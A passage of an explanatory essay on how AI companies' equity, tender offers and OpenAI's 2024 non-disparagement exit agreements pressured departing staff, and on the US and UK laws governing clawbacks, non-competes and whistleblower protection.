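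AI researchers have lucrative offers, which counts in favour of moderate deferral. But the model is about risks that the employer wants to take. A lab rushing to release an AI system could defer its researchers' pay for ten years and still promote the ones who cut corners, and if the pay is in shares, they will be worth most if the rushed release succeeds. So deferral is a poor way to make a reckless company careful. It is better suited to preventing theft, because shareholders don't want theft either and have no reason to offset the deferral elsewhere in the contract.

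The length of the British clawback periods matters too, because wrongdoing takes time to surface and the company can't punish it with a hostage it has already released. Suppose a lab would trace 40% of thefts to the right person within a year and 70% within four years. If the hold ends a year after the act, p can't be above 0.4, however large H is. Vesting dates don't account for this delay, because they depend on how long someone has worked.

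### What the companies pay and how much their staff have sold

OpenAI has no single standard grant, as SmartAsset notes, and some shares at both OpenAI and Anthropic have vested sooner than the usual one-year cliff would allow. Coxon waited six months at Anthropic for shares to vest. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, had about $700,000 in vested shares (Roytburg, 2026, *'I'm just stuck'*).

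The table lists the main recent share sales by staff at private AI companies, including SpaceX before it bought xAI. The OpenAI figures come from Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*, and the Anthropic figure comes from 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), which cites The Information.

| Company | Date | Amount | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
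| OpenAI | 2024 | $1.5 billion | – |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | about $7 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic | early 2026 | less than the $5–6 billion that investors offered | – |
| SpaceX | 2025 | up to $1.25 billion | $400 billion |

In the October 2025 sale, the roughly 525 people who stayed below OpenAI's $30 million cap sold an average of $8.3 million each, according to the Chinese technology outlet 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). Outside investors bought the shares in earlier rounds, but OpenAI itself bought them in August 2026. This gives OpenAI a slightly stronger incentive to exclude sellers, since it saves cash each time it does.

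Meta is already listed, so its staff do not depend on tender offers to sell their shares. It has competed for researchers with very large offers, some above $100 million according to 36氪. When SpaceX went public, it registered about 301 million shares for staff awards under its 2024 plan, according to its *Registration Statement on Form S-8*.

### What weakens the hold

Forfeiting a grant is much less of a threat to an employee if a rival will replace it. Once she moves, the rival holds whatever she has at stake. Offers of $100 million are large enough to replace nearly anyone's grant.

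Rivals reimburse people they want to hire for what they lose by leaving. Nobody has the same reason to reimburse a critic who leaves the industry or becomes unwelcome in it for speaking out. Competition between the companies therefore frees engineers who change jobs, but not these critics. It would also free a thief if a rival hired him before anyone discovered the theft.

The shorter the vesting cliff, the sooner employees hold shares that the company can't take back. If Coxon's shares had begun to vest after three months, he would have kept some of them. Companies that compete for staff still have reasons to vest shares early. SpaceX moved a vesting date from May to April 2026, before its listing, and Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026) explains that staff had been worried about how much stock they could sell.

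Tender offers release vested equity on a much larger scale. An engineer with $40 million in vested shares who sells $30 million has only $10 million left for the company to threaten, and she can now afford to lose it. 36氪 argues that OpenAI allowed these sales partly to stop Meta and others from taking its best people. If so, the company gave up some of its hold on staff to keep them. That was probably sensible, since a researcher who can never sell her shares has good reason to prefer a rival that pays in cash. Employees don't always sell as much as they can, however. Anthropic's sale may have been smaller partly because some employees expected a better price after the listing and kept their shares.

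A stock market listing can immediately end some of the company's powers over employees' shares. SpaceX's right to buy back shares under the 2015 plan expired when it listed in mid-2026. A temporary ban on selling, known as a lock-up, usually remains and normally lasts 180 days. Fortune (2026) explains that this reassures new investors and that Airbnb, Reddit and other technology companies have shortened or staggered the period. SpaceX's early employees can sell in stages over about ten months, according to The New York Times' *SpaceX’s bumpy ride on the stock market may get bumpier*. An ordinary lock-up ends on a schedule regardless of how anyone behaves, so it delays employees' sales without making their shares a hostage. After it ends, the company is left with unvested equity, any deferred cash, and any clawback rights in its contracts.

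Ho told Roytburg that he cannot sell his $700,000 in OpenAI shares until the company has listed and the lock-up has ended, and that the shares are a huge part of his net worth. Two months later, SmartAsset reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had ruled out a listing in 2026. With a standard lock-up, Ho can't sell on the stock market before about the middle of 2027.

None of this kept him quiet. The morning after he announced his departure, he wrote publicly that the leading labs were overvalued and that his former colleagues should sell if they could. If his comments had lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth of a percent, surely far more than they did, he would have lost $700. His shares could restrain him only if someone at OpenAI had the power to take them away or stop him from selling them because of what he had said.

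## How OpenAI's departure agreements worked and why they were withdrawn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal the terms of that promise, and told them they could lose their vested equity if they refused. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed this in Vox on 17 May, in an article that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Several of OpenAI's safety researchers had just left, and outsiders were wondering why former employees would not talk. On 22 May, Vox published the main documents with a second article by Piper, which North County Cruisers reposted.

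### A condition in the original grant

At the time, OpenAI paid much of its staff's compensation in profit participation units (PPUs), which give the holder a share of any future profits. Employees held these units through two holding companies named Aestas. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), one of the documents in Vox's collection, sets an ordinary vesting schedule, with a one-year cliff followed by monthly instalments over three years.

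The terms for vested units are much more unusual. A departing employee has 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company. If she doesn't, the company cancels her units as of the day she left and reduces her account to zero. She must also return any payments she has received on the units since that day.

The contract therefore required leavers to sign a release of claims from the start. The agreement lets the company write the release, which must be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". It protects a few of the leaver's rights, such as her claims over anything the company does after she has gone, but it doesn't stop the company from using the release to demand new promises from her. A recruit who noticed the condition would probably have expected to give up only the right to sue, since many employers ask leavers for a release, usually in exchange for some severance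 pay.

A new engineer could roughly estimate the cost of having to drop a lawsuit one day, but she could hardly negotiate a higher salary to compensate for a lifelong ban on criticizing the company, because she would first see the ban when she left.

She might have argued that a promise about future speech isn't a release of claims, and that she owed the company only a plain waiver. That seems a reasonable reading of the agreement, but she would have had to risk most of her savings to test it.

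### What leavers signed

The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to people who resigned begin with a short letter in which the company confirms the resignation and reminds the employee that she must sign a release within 60 days to keep her vested units. The release that follows becomes void if she doesn't sign it within seven days. In return for signing, she gets only to keep the units she has already earned.

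Employees who signed OpenAI's departure agreement gave up nearly every legal claim they might have had against the company, including claims over unpaid bonuses, discrimination and retaliation for whistleblowing. They also promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise also covered the company's officers, investors and affiliates, and it had no end date and no exception for true statements.

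The employee must also keep the terms of the release confidential "now and forever". She can tell her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser, spouse or partner, parents and children, but if any of them repeats the terms, she has broken the agreement and is liable.

Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The wording is slightly narrower, since it forbids disclosing the terms. In practice the difference is small, because someone who tells a friend that she isn't allowed to criticise OpenAI has disclosed the most important term.

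The release makes exceptions that let the employee give information to government agencies, obey court orders, talk about sexual harassment, and use any labour-law rights that she can't sign away. These exceptions would not cover an interview about a rushed safety test unless labour law protected it.

If OpenAI proves that a former employee breached the agreement, it can recover her equity, its legal costs and uncapped damages for all the harm she caused. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from about a week after Vox published the documents, points out that a critical blog post could, in the worst case, cost its author far more than she owned. One former employee replied in the comments that, according to recent legal advice, the agreement as a whole was unlikely to be enforceable, and that suing somebody over reasonable safety criticism would be completely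 against OpenAI's interests.

The 60-day deadline came from the grant and the LLC agreement, while the seven-day deadline came from the release. OpenAI could have given people more time to sign the release by sending a new copy, but it was reluctant to do so. When one person asked for another week to review the papers, a representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days", according to Vox. When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said it was "just doing things by the book".

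Anyone who did sign also declared that she had acted "without any duress or undue influence".

The secrecy clause also gave OpenAI less reason to worry about its reputation with recruits, since everyone who signed had promised not to disclose the terms. A person who refused to sign could describe the terms openly, but she risked losing all the equity she had earned.

### Reducing units to zero and closing the sales

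Vox also reported that a provision containing the phrase "sole and absolute discretion" allowed the company to reduce any dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. The text of the LLC agreement is narrower. The power applies only if the company has removed someone as a member of Aestas on one of a few listed grounds, and the end of employment is not one of them.

The most important ground is that the company has decided in good faith that keeping her as a full member would be "materially adverse" to its interests, or that there is cause to remove her. The other, more technical grounds concern people who became members improperly or broke assurances they had given, and holdings in which more than ten people have a financial interest.

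OpenAI could not cancel someone's units merely because it had fired her. But "materially adverse" conduct could include persistent criticism as easily as sabotage, and the company decided for itself what qualified. It could also backdate the cancellation to the act that prompted it and reclaim what it had paid her since.

The agreement lists breaking its confidentiality rules as a separate ground for removing a member but, oddly, not as a ground for reducing her units to zero. A serious leak would presumably count as materially adverse anyway, but the drafters gave the company a broad power to protect its interests without singling out the misuse of information, which would have been the easiest part to defend.

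OpenAI had two other powers over former employees. It could buy out their units for cash at fair market value at any time, whereas SpaceX had given itself six months to do so. OpenAI also controlled tender offers. The manager of Aestas, a company for which Altman signed, decided when a sale would happen, at what price, how many units people could sell, and who could take part. Former employees could not sell to anyone else without OpenAI's written consent, because it treats such transfers as void.

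Because these powers overlapped, OpenAI could give up one of them and keep nearly as much leverage. When one departing employee refused to sign the first release and consulted a lawyer, the company stopped telling him that it could cancel his units. Instead, it sent new papers warning that unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or any other sale it arranged. He described all this to Vox as the company's "legal retaliation toolbox".

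The new threat had advantages for the company. A court might well object to cancelling someone's units, since that takes away property she has earned, but leaving her out of a sale that the company has no obligation to hold is harder to challenge. The new threat also let OpenAI truthfully claim that it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, as Piper pointed out.

Exclusion is less severe for the leaver than cancellation, but still serious. Someone shut out in the spring of 2024 would have missed the tender offers in 2024, October 2025 and August 2026. His units might have become much more valuable, since OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion to $852 billion, but he could have turned them into cash only if the company bought him out or eventually went public.

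If the company cancelled a departing employee's units, it would adjust the other members' accounts, so in principle they would share what she lost. But a $2 million stake was only 0.0025% of a company worth $80 billion, and OpenAI had much more to gain from her promise to stay silent.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance. He resigned two years later and refused to sign the departure agreement. He explained his refusal in a LessWrong discussion that simeon_c started to suggest that AI safety funders might compensate him for the money he stood to lose.

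Kokotajlo wrote that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, but that he had taken on no new obligations when he left. He wanted to be able to criticise the company in the future, though he was "not sure what I'd want to say yet" and was "a bit scared of media attention".

He therefore gave up the money without a particular warning in mind. Most people would give up less money for a freedom they might never use than for the chance to publish something they already believed was urgent. Under the release, leavers had a week to decide whether they would ever want to criticise OpenAI, including over things it had not yet done. Someone with no complaint in 2024 could sign sincerely and have one by 2027.

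The published estimates of Kokotajlo's stake are similar. He found it hard to value but thought it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. TIME put it at approximately $2 million, and The New York Times had put it at about $1.7 million in June 2024. If these are right, the family had roughly $300,000 to $350,000 apart from the units. He told people in the discussion that his family was doing fine and not to worry.

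It is less clear what happened to the units. In the discussion he called them "the equity I gave up", so he evidently believed they were gone. Soon afterwards, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, even when people hadn't signed, and never would. By that account, he still owned his. TIME's profile later in the year doesn't resolve this, since it says his refusal "would have cost him" $2 million.

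### Apologies and signatures

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after the first article. He wrote that the company had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign a separation or non-disparagement agreement. He said he hadn't known about the provision and should have, and called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message leaked to Vox that the provision had existed since 2019 and that "the team did catch this" about a month before. He took responsibility for the delay.

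The documents that Vox published four days after Altman's apology made these statements harder to accept. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the exit letter containing the 60-day condition. The name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, is on the release. Piper found three signatures approving the LLC agreement, dated 10 April 2023, on its last page, and all three were Altman's.

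Altman's signatures don't prove that he knew about the condition. The agreement runs to more than fifty pages of dense legal text, and chief executives sign many contracts they haven't read. It is harder to believe that the company's lawyers and personnel staff had overlooked it. Kwon's letter is short and states the condition in one plain sentence. That spring, representatives were reminding departing employees of it by email, and when one man resisted, someone threatened to use another power against him.

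Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, and whether his statement contradicted his signature. OpenAI answered neither question directly. Kwon replied that the company was sorry for the distress and was working to fix the problem as quickly as possible.

### How a threat can work without being carried out

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who refused to sign. Vox reported no case in which it had. This suggests that OpenAI treated departing employees less harshly than its agreements allowed.

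The absence of cancellations is weak evidence about whether the threat worked. If every departing employee believes that refusing to sign will cost her $2 million, everyone signs and the company has nothing to cancel. We would also expect no cancellations if nobody took the clause seriously.

The behaviour of departing employees is better evidence. According to Piper, most gave in to the pressure. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates from an incomplete list of former staff that more than 500 people may have signed. Kokotajlo is perhaps the most telling case, because even he, who decided to accept the loss, thought the company would carry out its threat.

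Even a small chance that OpenAI would cancel a leaver's equity could be enough to make her sign. Suppose she had $2 million in vested units and would have given up $50,000 to remain free to criticise the company. She would sign unless she thought the chance of cancellation was below 2.5%. After an email from the company warning that her equity was at risk, few people would have been confident that the chance was so low. She also couldn't easily have found out that earlier refusers had kept their units, because most of the people she might have asked had promised not to discuss the terms.

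The number of signatures overstates how many people the equity kept quiet. One signatory who later worked at METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote in the comments on *Canaries* that fear of a financial penalty had never affected any of their decisions. They had sold all their OpenAI equity the year before and had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. The duty of confidentiality discouraged criticism more, as did the informal ways a laboratory can make life difficult for a critic or the critic's former colleagues.

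The 60-day condition gave almost no protection against a rogue insider. An employee who had copied secret files and meant to sell them would have signed the release at once, because signing would have done him no harm and refusing would have drawn attention to him. Only people who expected to sue or criticise the company had much reason to hesitate, so the condition put pressure on exactly those people.

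The release gave OpenAI one protection against theft, the power to take back the equity of a former employee who disclosed its secrets. The company seems to have given up that power along with the others, since its promise never to take away vested equity had no exception for theft.

The arrangement was mostly a threat under Williamson's distinction between a commitment and a threat, because it put earned units at risk and offered nothing new in return. In a comment to Vox, California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

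This also helps to explain why OpenAI gave way so quickly. The first article caused what Piper's sources inside the company called a firestorm. Current employees held the same kind of units on the same terms, and they had now learned that pay they considered their own was conditional. Rival laboratories were keen to hire them. Cancelling even one critic's units that week would have confirmed employees' fears. The threat had become much less believable because carrying it out would have badly damaged OpenAI.

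OpenAI said the language didn't reflect its values. Altman and Kwon said staff had begun to correct the paperwork about a month before the first article, which may be true. But the provision had been in place for five years without public knowledge, and the company withdrew it about five days after it was reported.

### What OpenAI gave back

On 22 May OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It said it would also release former employees from the non-disparagement clauses they had already signed, unless the obligation was mutual.

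A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the former employee, and OpenAI may not have wanted to release her while staying bound itself. The exception for mutual clauses could still matter a good deal, because people usually have to negotiate to get one, and those with enough bargaining power to do so are likely to be senior. If so, those still barred from criticising OpenAI may have included some of its best-informed potential critics.

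OpenAI then wrote to former staff, but the wording varied. Some were told that the company did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, while others were released from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses only. A statement of intention is weaker than a release because intentions can change. The original agreement could also be amended only in writing signed by both parties, so the METR employee wondered whether an email from one side had any legal effect. The answer is uncertain, but OpenAI would at least have been embarrassed to break such a public promise by suing someone.

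The secrecy clause made it harder for people to say they had been released. OpenAI released one person, who had worked there in 2017 before it gave staff equity, from the promise not to criticise it but not from the promise to keep the agreement confidential. This person wanted to announce the release but realised that doing so would reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI gave permission when asked. Others may have been just as cautious and never asked. When *Canaries* appeared, only five people had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them.

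The post proposed a way around this, borrowed from technology companies that once published notices saying they had never received a secret government demand for data. When a notice disappeared, readers could infer that the company had probably received one. Similarly, former OpenAI staff who were free to speak would say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative. The idea was especially relevant to former staff who had gone on to work in AI policy or safety evaluation, where outsiders might take their silence about OpenAI as a sign of approval.

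None of this dealt with tender offers, and Piper urged the company to promise that it would not exclude people from them for criticising it or refusing to sign. OpenAI gave a partial answer about a month later, telling staff in an internal document that it would not enforce any provision forcing them to sell their equity back at fair market value, as Newsio (2024) reported. It also promised to stop excluding former employees who now worked for competitors.

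That second promise is hard to reconcile with what a spokesperson had told Vox in May, that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". Perhaps OpenAI had never applied the exclusion. Current employees still had priority if people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. This rule gives staff another reason to stay, but it doesn't treat former employees who criticise the company worse than those who don't.

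### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower laws are not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that concerned the signatories are not yet regulated.

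They asked the companies to accept four principles. First, a company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate against such criticism by interfering with anyone's vested economic benefits. Second, it should set up an anonymous process for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, it should support a culture of open criticism, as long as people protect trade secrets. Fourth, it should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

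The wording about vested benefits was broad enough to cover both cancellation and exclusion from a tender offer. The last principle was the most demanding. It would have required a company to tolerate leaks when other channels had failed, and an employee and her employer may disagree about whether they have. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was important and that it already had an anonymous hotline. It did not adopt the four principles as a package.

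By this time Kokotajlo was publicly criticizing OpenAI. In a New York Times interview quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he said the company was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build artificial general intelligence. If he had signed the release, this remark could easily have counted as a breach.

On 13 July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. The SEC has a rule against impeding people who want to report violations to it. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They wanted the SEC to inspect all the agreements and fine OpenAI for each improper one.

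The exit papers from 2024 support this complaint only in part. They expressly allowed departing employees to give information to any state or federal agency. But employees had to waive their right to money from claims an agency pursued on their behalf, and a reader could take that to include a reward. A separate clause forbade them to disclose proprietary information without the chief operating officer's written consent. It did not repeat the exception for agencies, so a nervous employee without a lawyer might well have concluded that she needed consent before going to one. The complaint also concerned other agreements, including those people signed when they were hired.

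OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make disclosures that the law shields from retaliation. It added that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July. Along with questions about safety, they asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns publicly. Kwon answered at the end of the month that the company would not enforce the agreements, again with an exception for mutual ones. On 1 August Altman went a little further and wrote that in May OpenAI had voided the provisions allowing it to cancel vested equity, which he maintained it had never done. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had received a copy of the whistleblowers' complaint,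 wrote to the company the same day to ask for its current agreements so that he could check the changes.

By the end of 2024 the SEC had announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements. It usually keeps investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so it may have investigated OpenAI without announcing it.

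## Checking whether the clause is lawful and enforceable

OpenAI dropped its departure terms before any court had ruled on them, so nobody knows for certain whether it could have cancelled Kokotajlo's units. A company that writes a similar clause today has to predict whether a court would enforce it. The answer can depend on the state, because the same wording in a grant agreement can be routine in Delaware and void in California. The company's lawyers would first check whether it may take the shares at all, since the threat is empty if it can't. They would then look at how the clause affects speech and at the few laws that deal specifically with AI.

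### Earned and unearned pay in California

California employers must pay all earned wages immediately when they dismiss someone, and within 72 hours when someone quits without notice. Section 221 of the state's Labor Code forbids them to take back wages they have already paid. Under section 219, no private agreement can set these rules aside.

The leading case on stock began with 82 shares awarded to David Schachter, a stockbroker at a firm that later became part of Citigroup. He had chosen to take 5% of his 1995 pay in company stock at a 25% discount. Under the plan, if he resigned or the company dismissed him for cause within two years of an award, he lost both the stock and the pay he had given up for it. He resigned in March 1996 and later sued on behalf of former employees in the same position, arguing that the company owed him at least the cash.

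In *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), the California Supreme Court ruled against the employee, Schachter. The court accepted that restricted stock is a wage, but held that employees earn incentive pay only when they meet its conditions. Schachter had not stayed for the required two years, so the company owed him nothing more.

That makes ordinary forfeiture legally safe for the company. An engineer who resigns halfway through vesting a grant of 20,000 shares loses the unvested 10,000, and California law allows this. The same reasoning ought to protect the other 10,000. If stock is a wage and she has met the condition for earning it, a clawback takes back wages. But the court did not have to decide that point, and the form of the equity may matter. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that stock options were not wages under section 221 because they were not money. A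 company could argue the same about unusual instruments such as OpenAI's PPUs.

If PPUs were wages, OpenAI's old condition also conflicted with section 206.5 of the Labor Code, which forbids an employer to make someone release a wage claim before it has paid the wages due. OpenAI demanded a general release in exchange for equity the employee had already earned.

A company might try to avoid all this by declaring that shares are not "earned" until two years after the engineer leaves. *Schachter* gives this approach some support, because the judges looked to the plan's own terms to decide when pay is earned. But they also distinguished incentive pay, which they described as a way to obtain "efficient and faithful service", from vacation pay, which an employer can't cancel because it is compensation for past work. A delayed payment fits that description of incentive pay fairly well if it depends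 on the engineer not having stolen files while employed, but a condition on what she tells a newspaper a year after leaving has little to do with her service. No court seems to have made this distinction for AI equity, so a company that relied on it would be taking a risk.

The opinion is also relevant if a company dismisses someone just before a large block vests. Under its plan, Citigroup returned the cash, without interest, to anyone it dismissed without cause. The California Supreme Court noted that this was consistent with contract law, which doesn't let one side profit by preventing the other from completing the bargain. An employee dismissed without cause may be able to claim a proportionate share of a promised bonus.

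### Paying people not to compete

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids every contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. An employer cannot avoid this rule by threatening an employee with a financial loss instead of seeking a court order. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), a company stopped paying a retired employee's pension because he had gone to work for a competitor, and the state's supreme court held that the pension condition allowing this was void. Since 2024, an employer that tries to enforce a void non-compete commits a civil violation, wherever the contract was signed, and the employee can sue for damages and legal fees.

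Ordinary vesting is enforceable in California because an employee who leaves forfeits her unvested shares whatever she does next. A clause that cancels them only if she joins a rival would probably be unenforceable, even though she would lose her shares in fewer situations. A company might prefer that narrower clause because it lets people who retire keep their shares, but it probably can't use it in California.

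Delaware's courts take almost the opposite view, which matters to AI employees elsewhere because so many American companies are Delaware entities and choose its law for their grants. In the main case, Cantor Fitzgerald, a New York financial firm organised as a partnership, had withheld $9 million from six former partners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cantor Defeats Ex-Partners With Ruling on Noncompete Pacts* (2024). The partnership agreement said that partners who left would lose deferred payments if they competed. A lower court found the restriction unreasonably broad, but the state's supreme court reversed that decision in January 2024. It held that judges should not review such a term for reasonableness at all, according to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Forfeiture-for-Competition Provision in Limited Partnership Agreement* (2024).

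This rests on the employee choice doctrine. A non-compete forbids an employee to take a competing job, while a forfeiture clause lets her take it but makes her give up her deferred equity. Because she agreed to that term, the court enforces it.

In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court extended the doctrine to employees' stock agreements. Rutledge, a plant manager at the car-parts company LKQ on a salary of $109,000, resigned in 2021 and joined a competitor. LKQ demanded the hundreds of thousands of dollars he had made from shares received over eight years, all of which had long since vested and been sold. Cantor's partners were sophisticated and had not yet received the money at stake, but the court held that it made no difference that LKQ wanted money back instead of withholding it.

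Rutledge had also signed an ordinary non-compete governed by Illinois law, which the courts refused to enforce because it was too broad. He was free to take the job, but he could still owe LKQ years of stock income for taking it. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the federal appeals court then sent the case back to decide whether he had breached the stock agreements, without examining whether they were reasonable.

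The doctrine applies only to people who leave voluntarily. The Delaware Supreme Court also left open whether it covers a clawback so long and so ruinous that an unsophisticated employee has no real choice. A well-paid AI researcher would have difficulty claiming to be unsophisticated, though $2 million might well be most of what she owns.

Another Delaware case briefly gave employees a different defence. Alan Doorly worked for a fire-safety company whose new owner granted him equity in return for promises that included restrictive covenants (limits on what he could do after leaving). The company dismissed him for cause, which automatically cancelled the equity, and then tried to enforce the covenants. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Restrictive Covenants Unenforceable Where Consideration Forfeited* (2025) describes the first ruling, which went in Doorly's favour. The court found the covenants unenforceable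 because the company had taken back the equity it gave him in exchange for them.

If that ruling had stood, a company would have had to choose between cancelling a former employee's shares and enforcing her covenants. But the Delaware Supreme Court reversed it on 3 February 2026 (Micheletti, Parker and West, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract*). The court held that enforcing an automatic forfeiture does not by itself make the rest of the agreement unenforceable, so a company can now cancel the shares and still hold the former employee to any covenants that are otherwise valid. Older advice that relies on the first ruling is out of date.

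All of these Delaware cases are about competition, and it is an open question whether the doctrine also covers speech. A company would argue that an employee paid to stay silent has a choice, just as Rutledge did. She could reply that the doctrine rests partly on the idea that forfeiture doesn't deprive the public of her services, whereas paying for her silence does deprive the public of a warning. Delaware courts will override a contract when a public policy outweighs freedom of contract, but they don't often find one that does.

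A Delaware choice-of-law clause won't necessarily help a company whose staff live in California. Section 925 of the California Labor Code lets employees who mainly live and work in the state cancel a term that was a condition of their employment if it would deprive them of California law in a dispute arising there. Employees whose own lawyer negotiated the term don't have this right, so a senior researcher who hired a lawyer could end up with less protection than a junior one who didn't.

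### Speech to regulators

Even where a company is allowed to take the shares, it may not be allowed to use them to keep people quiet. The most developed American rule is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which dates from 2011. It forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that the agreement silenced anybody.

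The hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid a $10 million penalty in September 2023. Its employment agreements prohibited staff from giving confidential information to outsiders and made no exception for whistleblowers. It also used deferred compensation and other benefits as a hostage, since about 400 departing employees could not receive them until they signed a release stating that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency.

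The firm issued a policy in 2017 telling staff that they could talk to regulators. But it left the contradictory wording in its employment agreements until 2019 and in its release until 2023, and the SEC did not accept that the policy fixed the problem. A lab that publicly promises not to enforce a clause but leaves it in the paperwork should expect the same response.

Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, paid $225,000 the same month. Its separation agreements expressly allowed people to file complaints with government agencies, but made them give up any reward for doing so. Private companies can therefore break the rule, and an agreement that allows complaints can still break it by removing the incentive to file them. Whistleblowers complained to the SEC about, among other things, a waiver in OpenAI's 2024 exit papers that looked rather similar.

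Rule 21F-17 doesn't help an employee whose concern has nothing to do with securities law. The SEC may be interested if her company tells investors that it tests every model thoroughly and she knows it doesn't, but there may be no securities violation to report if the company tests badly without making that claim. The rule also doesn't cover talking to journalists.

Showing confidential files to an official could also breach trade-secret law. But the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity from trade-secret liability if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with staff. An employer that leaves it out can't recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues that employee under the Act. The immunity doesn't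 cover posting the files online.

### Speech to everyone else

California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, does protect some public speech. An employer can't use a non-disparagement clause to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, either as a condition of employment or in a separation agreement. The clause must tell them that they remain free to discuss harassment, discrimination and any other conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. With a separation agreement, the employer must also give them at least five business days to consult a lawyer. (OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have left just enough time.)

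An employee can therefore tell a newspaper if she believes that her managers broke the law in the workplace. The Act does not protect her if she believes that they rushed a safety test but did so lawfully, and a company may still pay her to keep quiet about it.

The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the federal law on collective action by workers, once seemed to offer broader protection. In *McLaren Macomb* (February 2023), it ruled that a Michigan hospital had broken the law merely by offering eleven furloughed workers severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in September 2024, but on narrower grounds. In February 2025 the Board's new acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that had told officials to apply the decision widely. That didn't overturn the decision, which only the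 Board or a court can do. A company therefore can't safely assume that the decision no longer applies, but an employee with $2 million at stake would be wise to check its current status before relying on it.

Its coverage is also a poor match for AI labs. The underlying law excludes supervisors and managers, who often know the most. It protects workers who act together over their pay and conditions, so it may not protect a researcher who acts alone to warn of a danger to the public.

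British law protects workers the most of those considered here. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any agreement between a worker and her employer void to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. To qualify, she must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information shows one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including crime, breach of a legal duty, and danger to anyone's health or safety. A danger to health or safety counts even if no one has broken the law.

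She can make such a disclosure to her employer or an official body fairly easily. To go to the press, she normally has to believe that what she says is substantially true, and she must act reasonably and not for personal gain. She must also have raised the matter already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The conditions are looser when the failure is exceptionally serious.

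Two difficulties remain for someone worried about AI. The danger must be "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna* (2004), which concerned a breach of legal duty, an appeal tribunal read that word as meaning more probable than not. A researcher who thinks her lab's next model has a 5% chance of helping to cause a disaster might have an excellent reason to speak and still not meet that test. She must also disclose information, so telling an interviewer that the managers are careless, without supporting facts, probably wouldn't count.

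Section 43J also refers to agreements with the employer, but a British engineer's shares may come from an American parent company. A tribunal might disregard that distinction, though a company's lawyers would surely raise it.

### What the AI-specific laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to protect whistleblowers at companies that build the most advanced AI models. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, or retaliate against her for making one. A report is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken another part of the act, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from a catastrophic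 risk.

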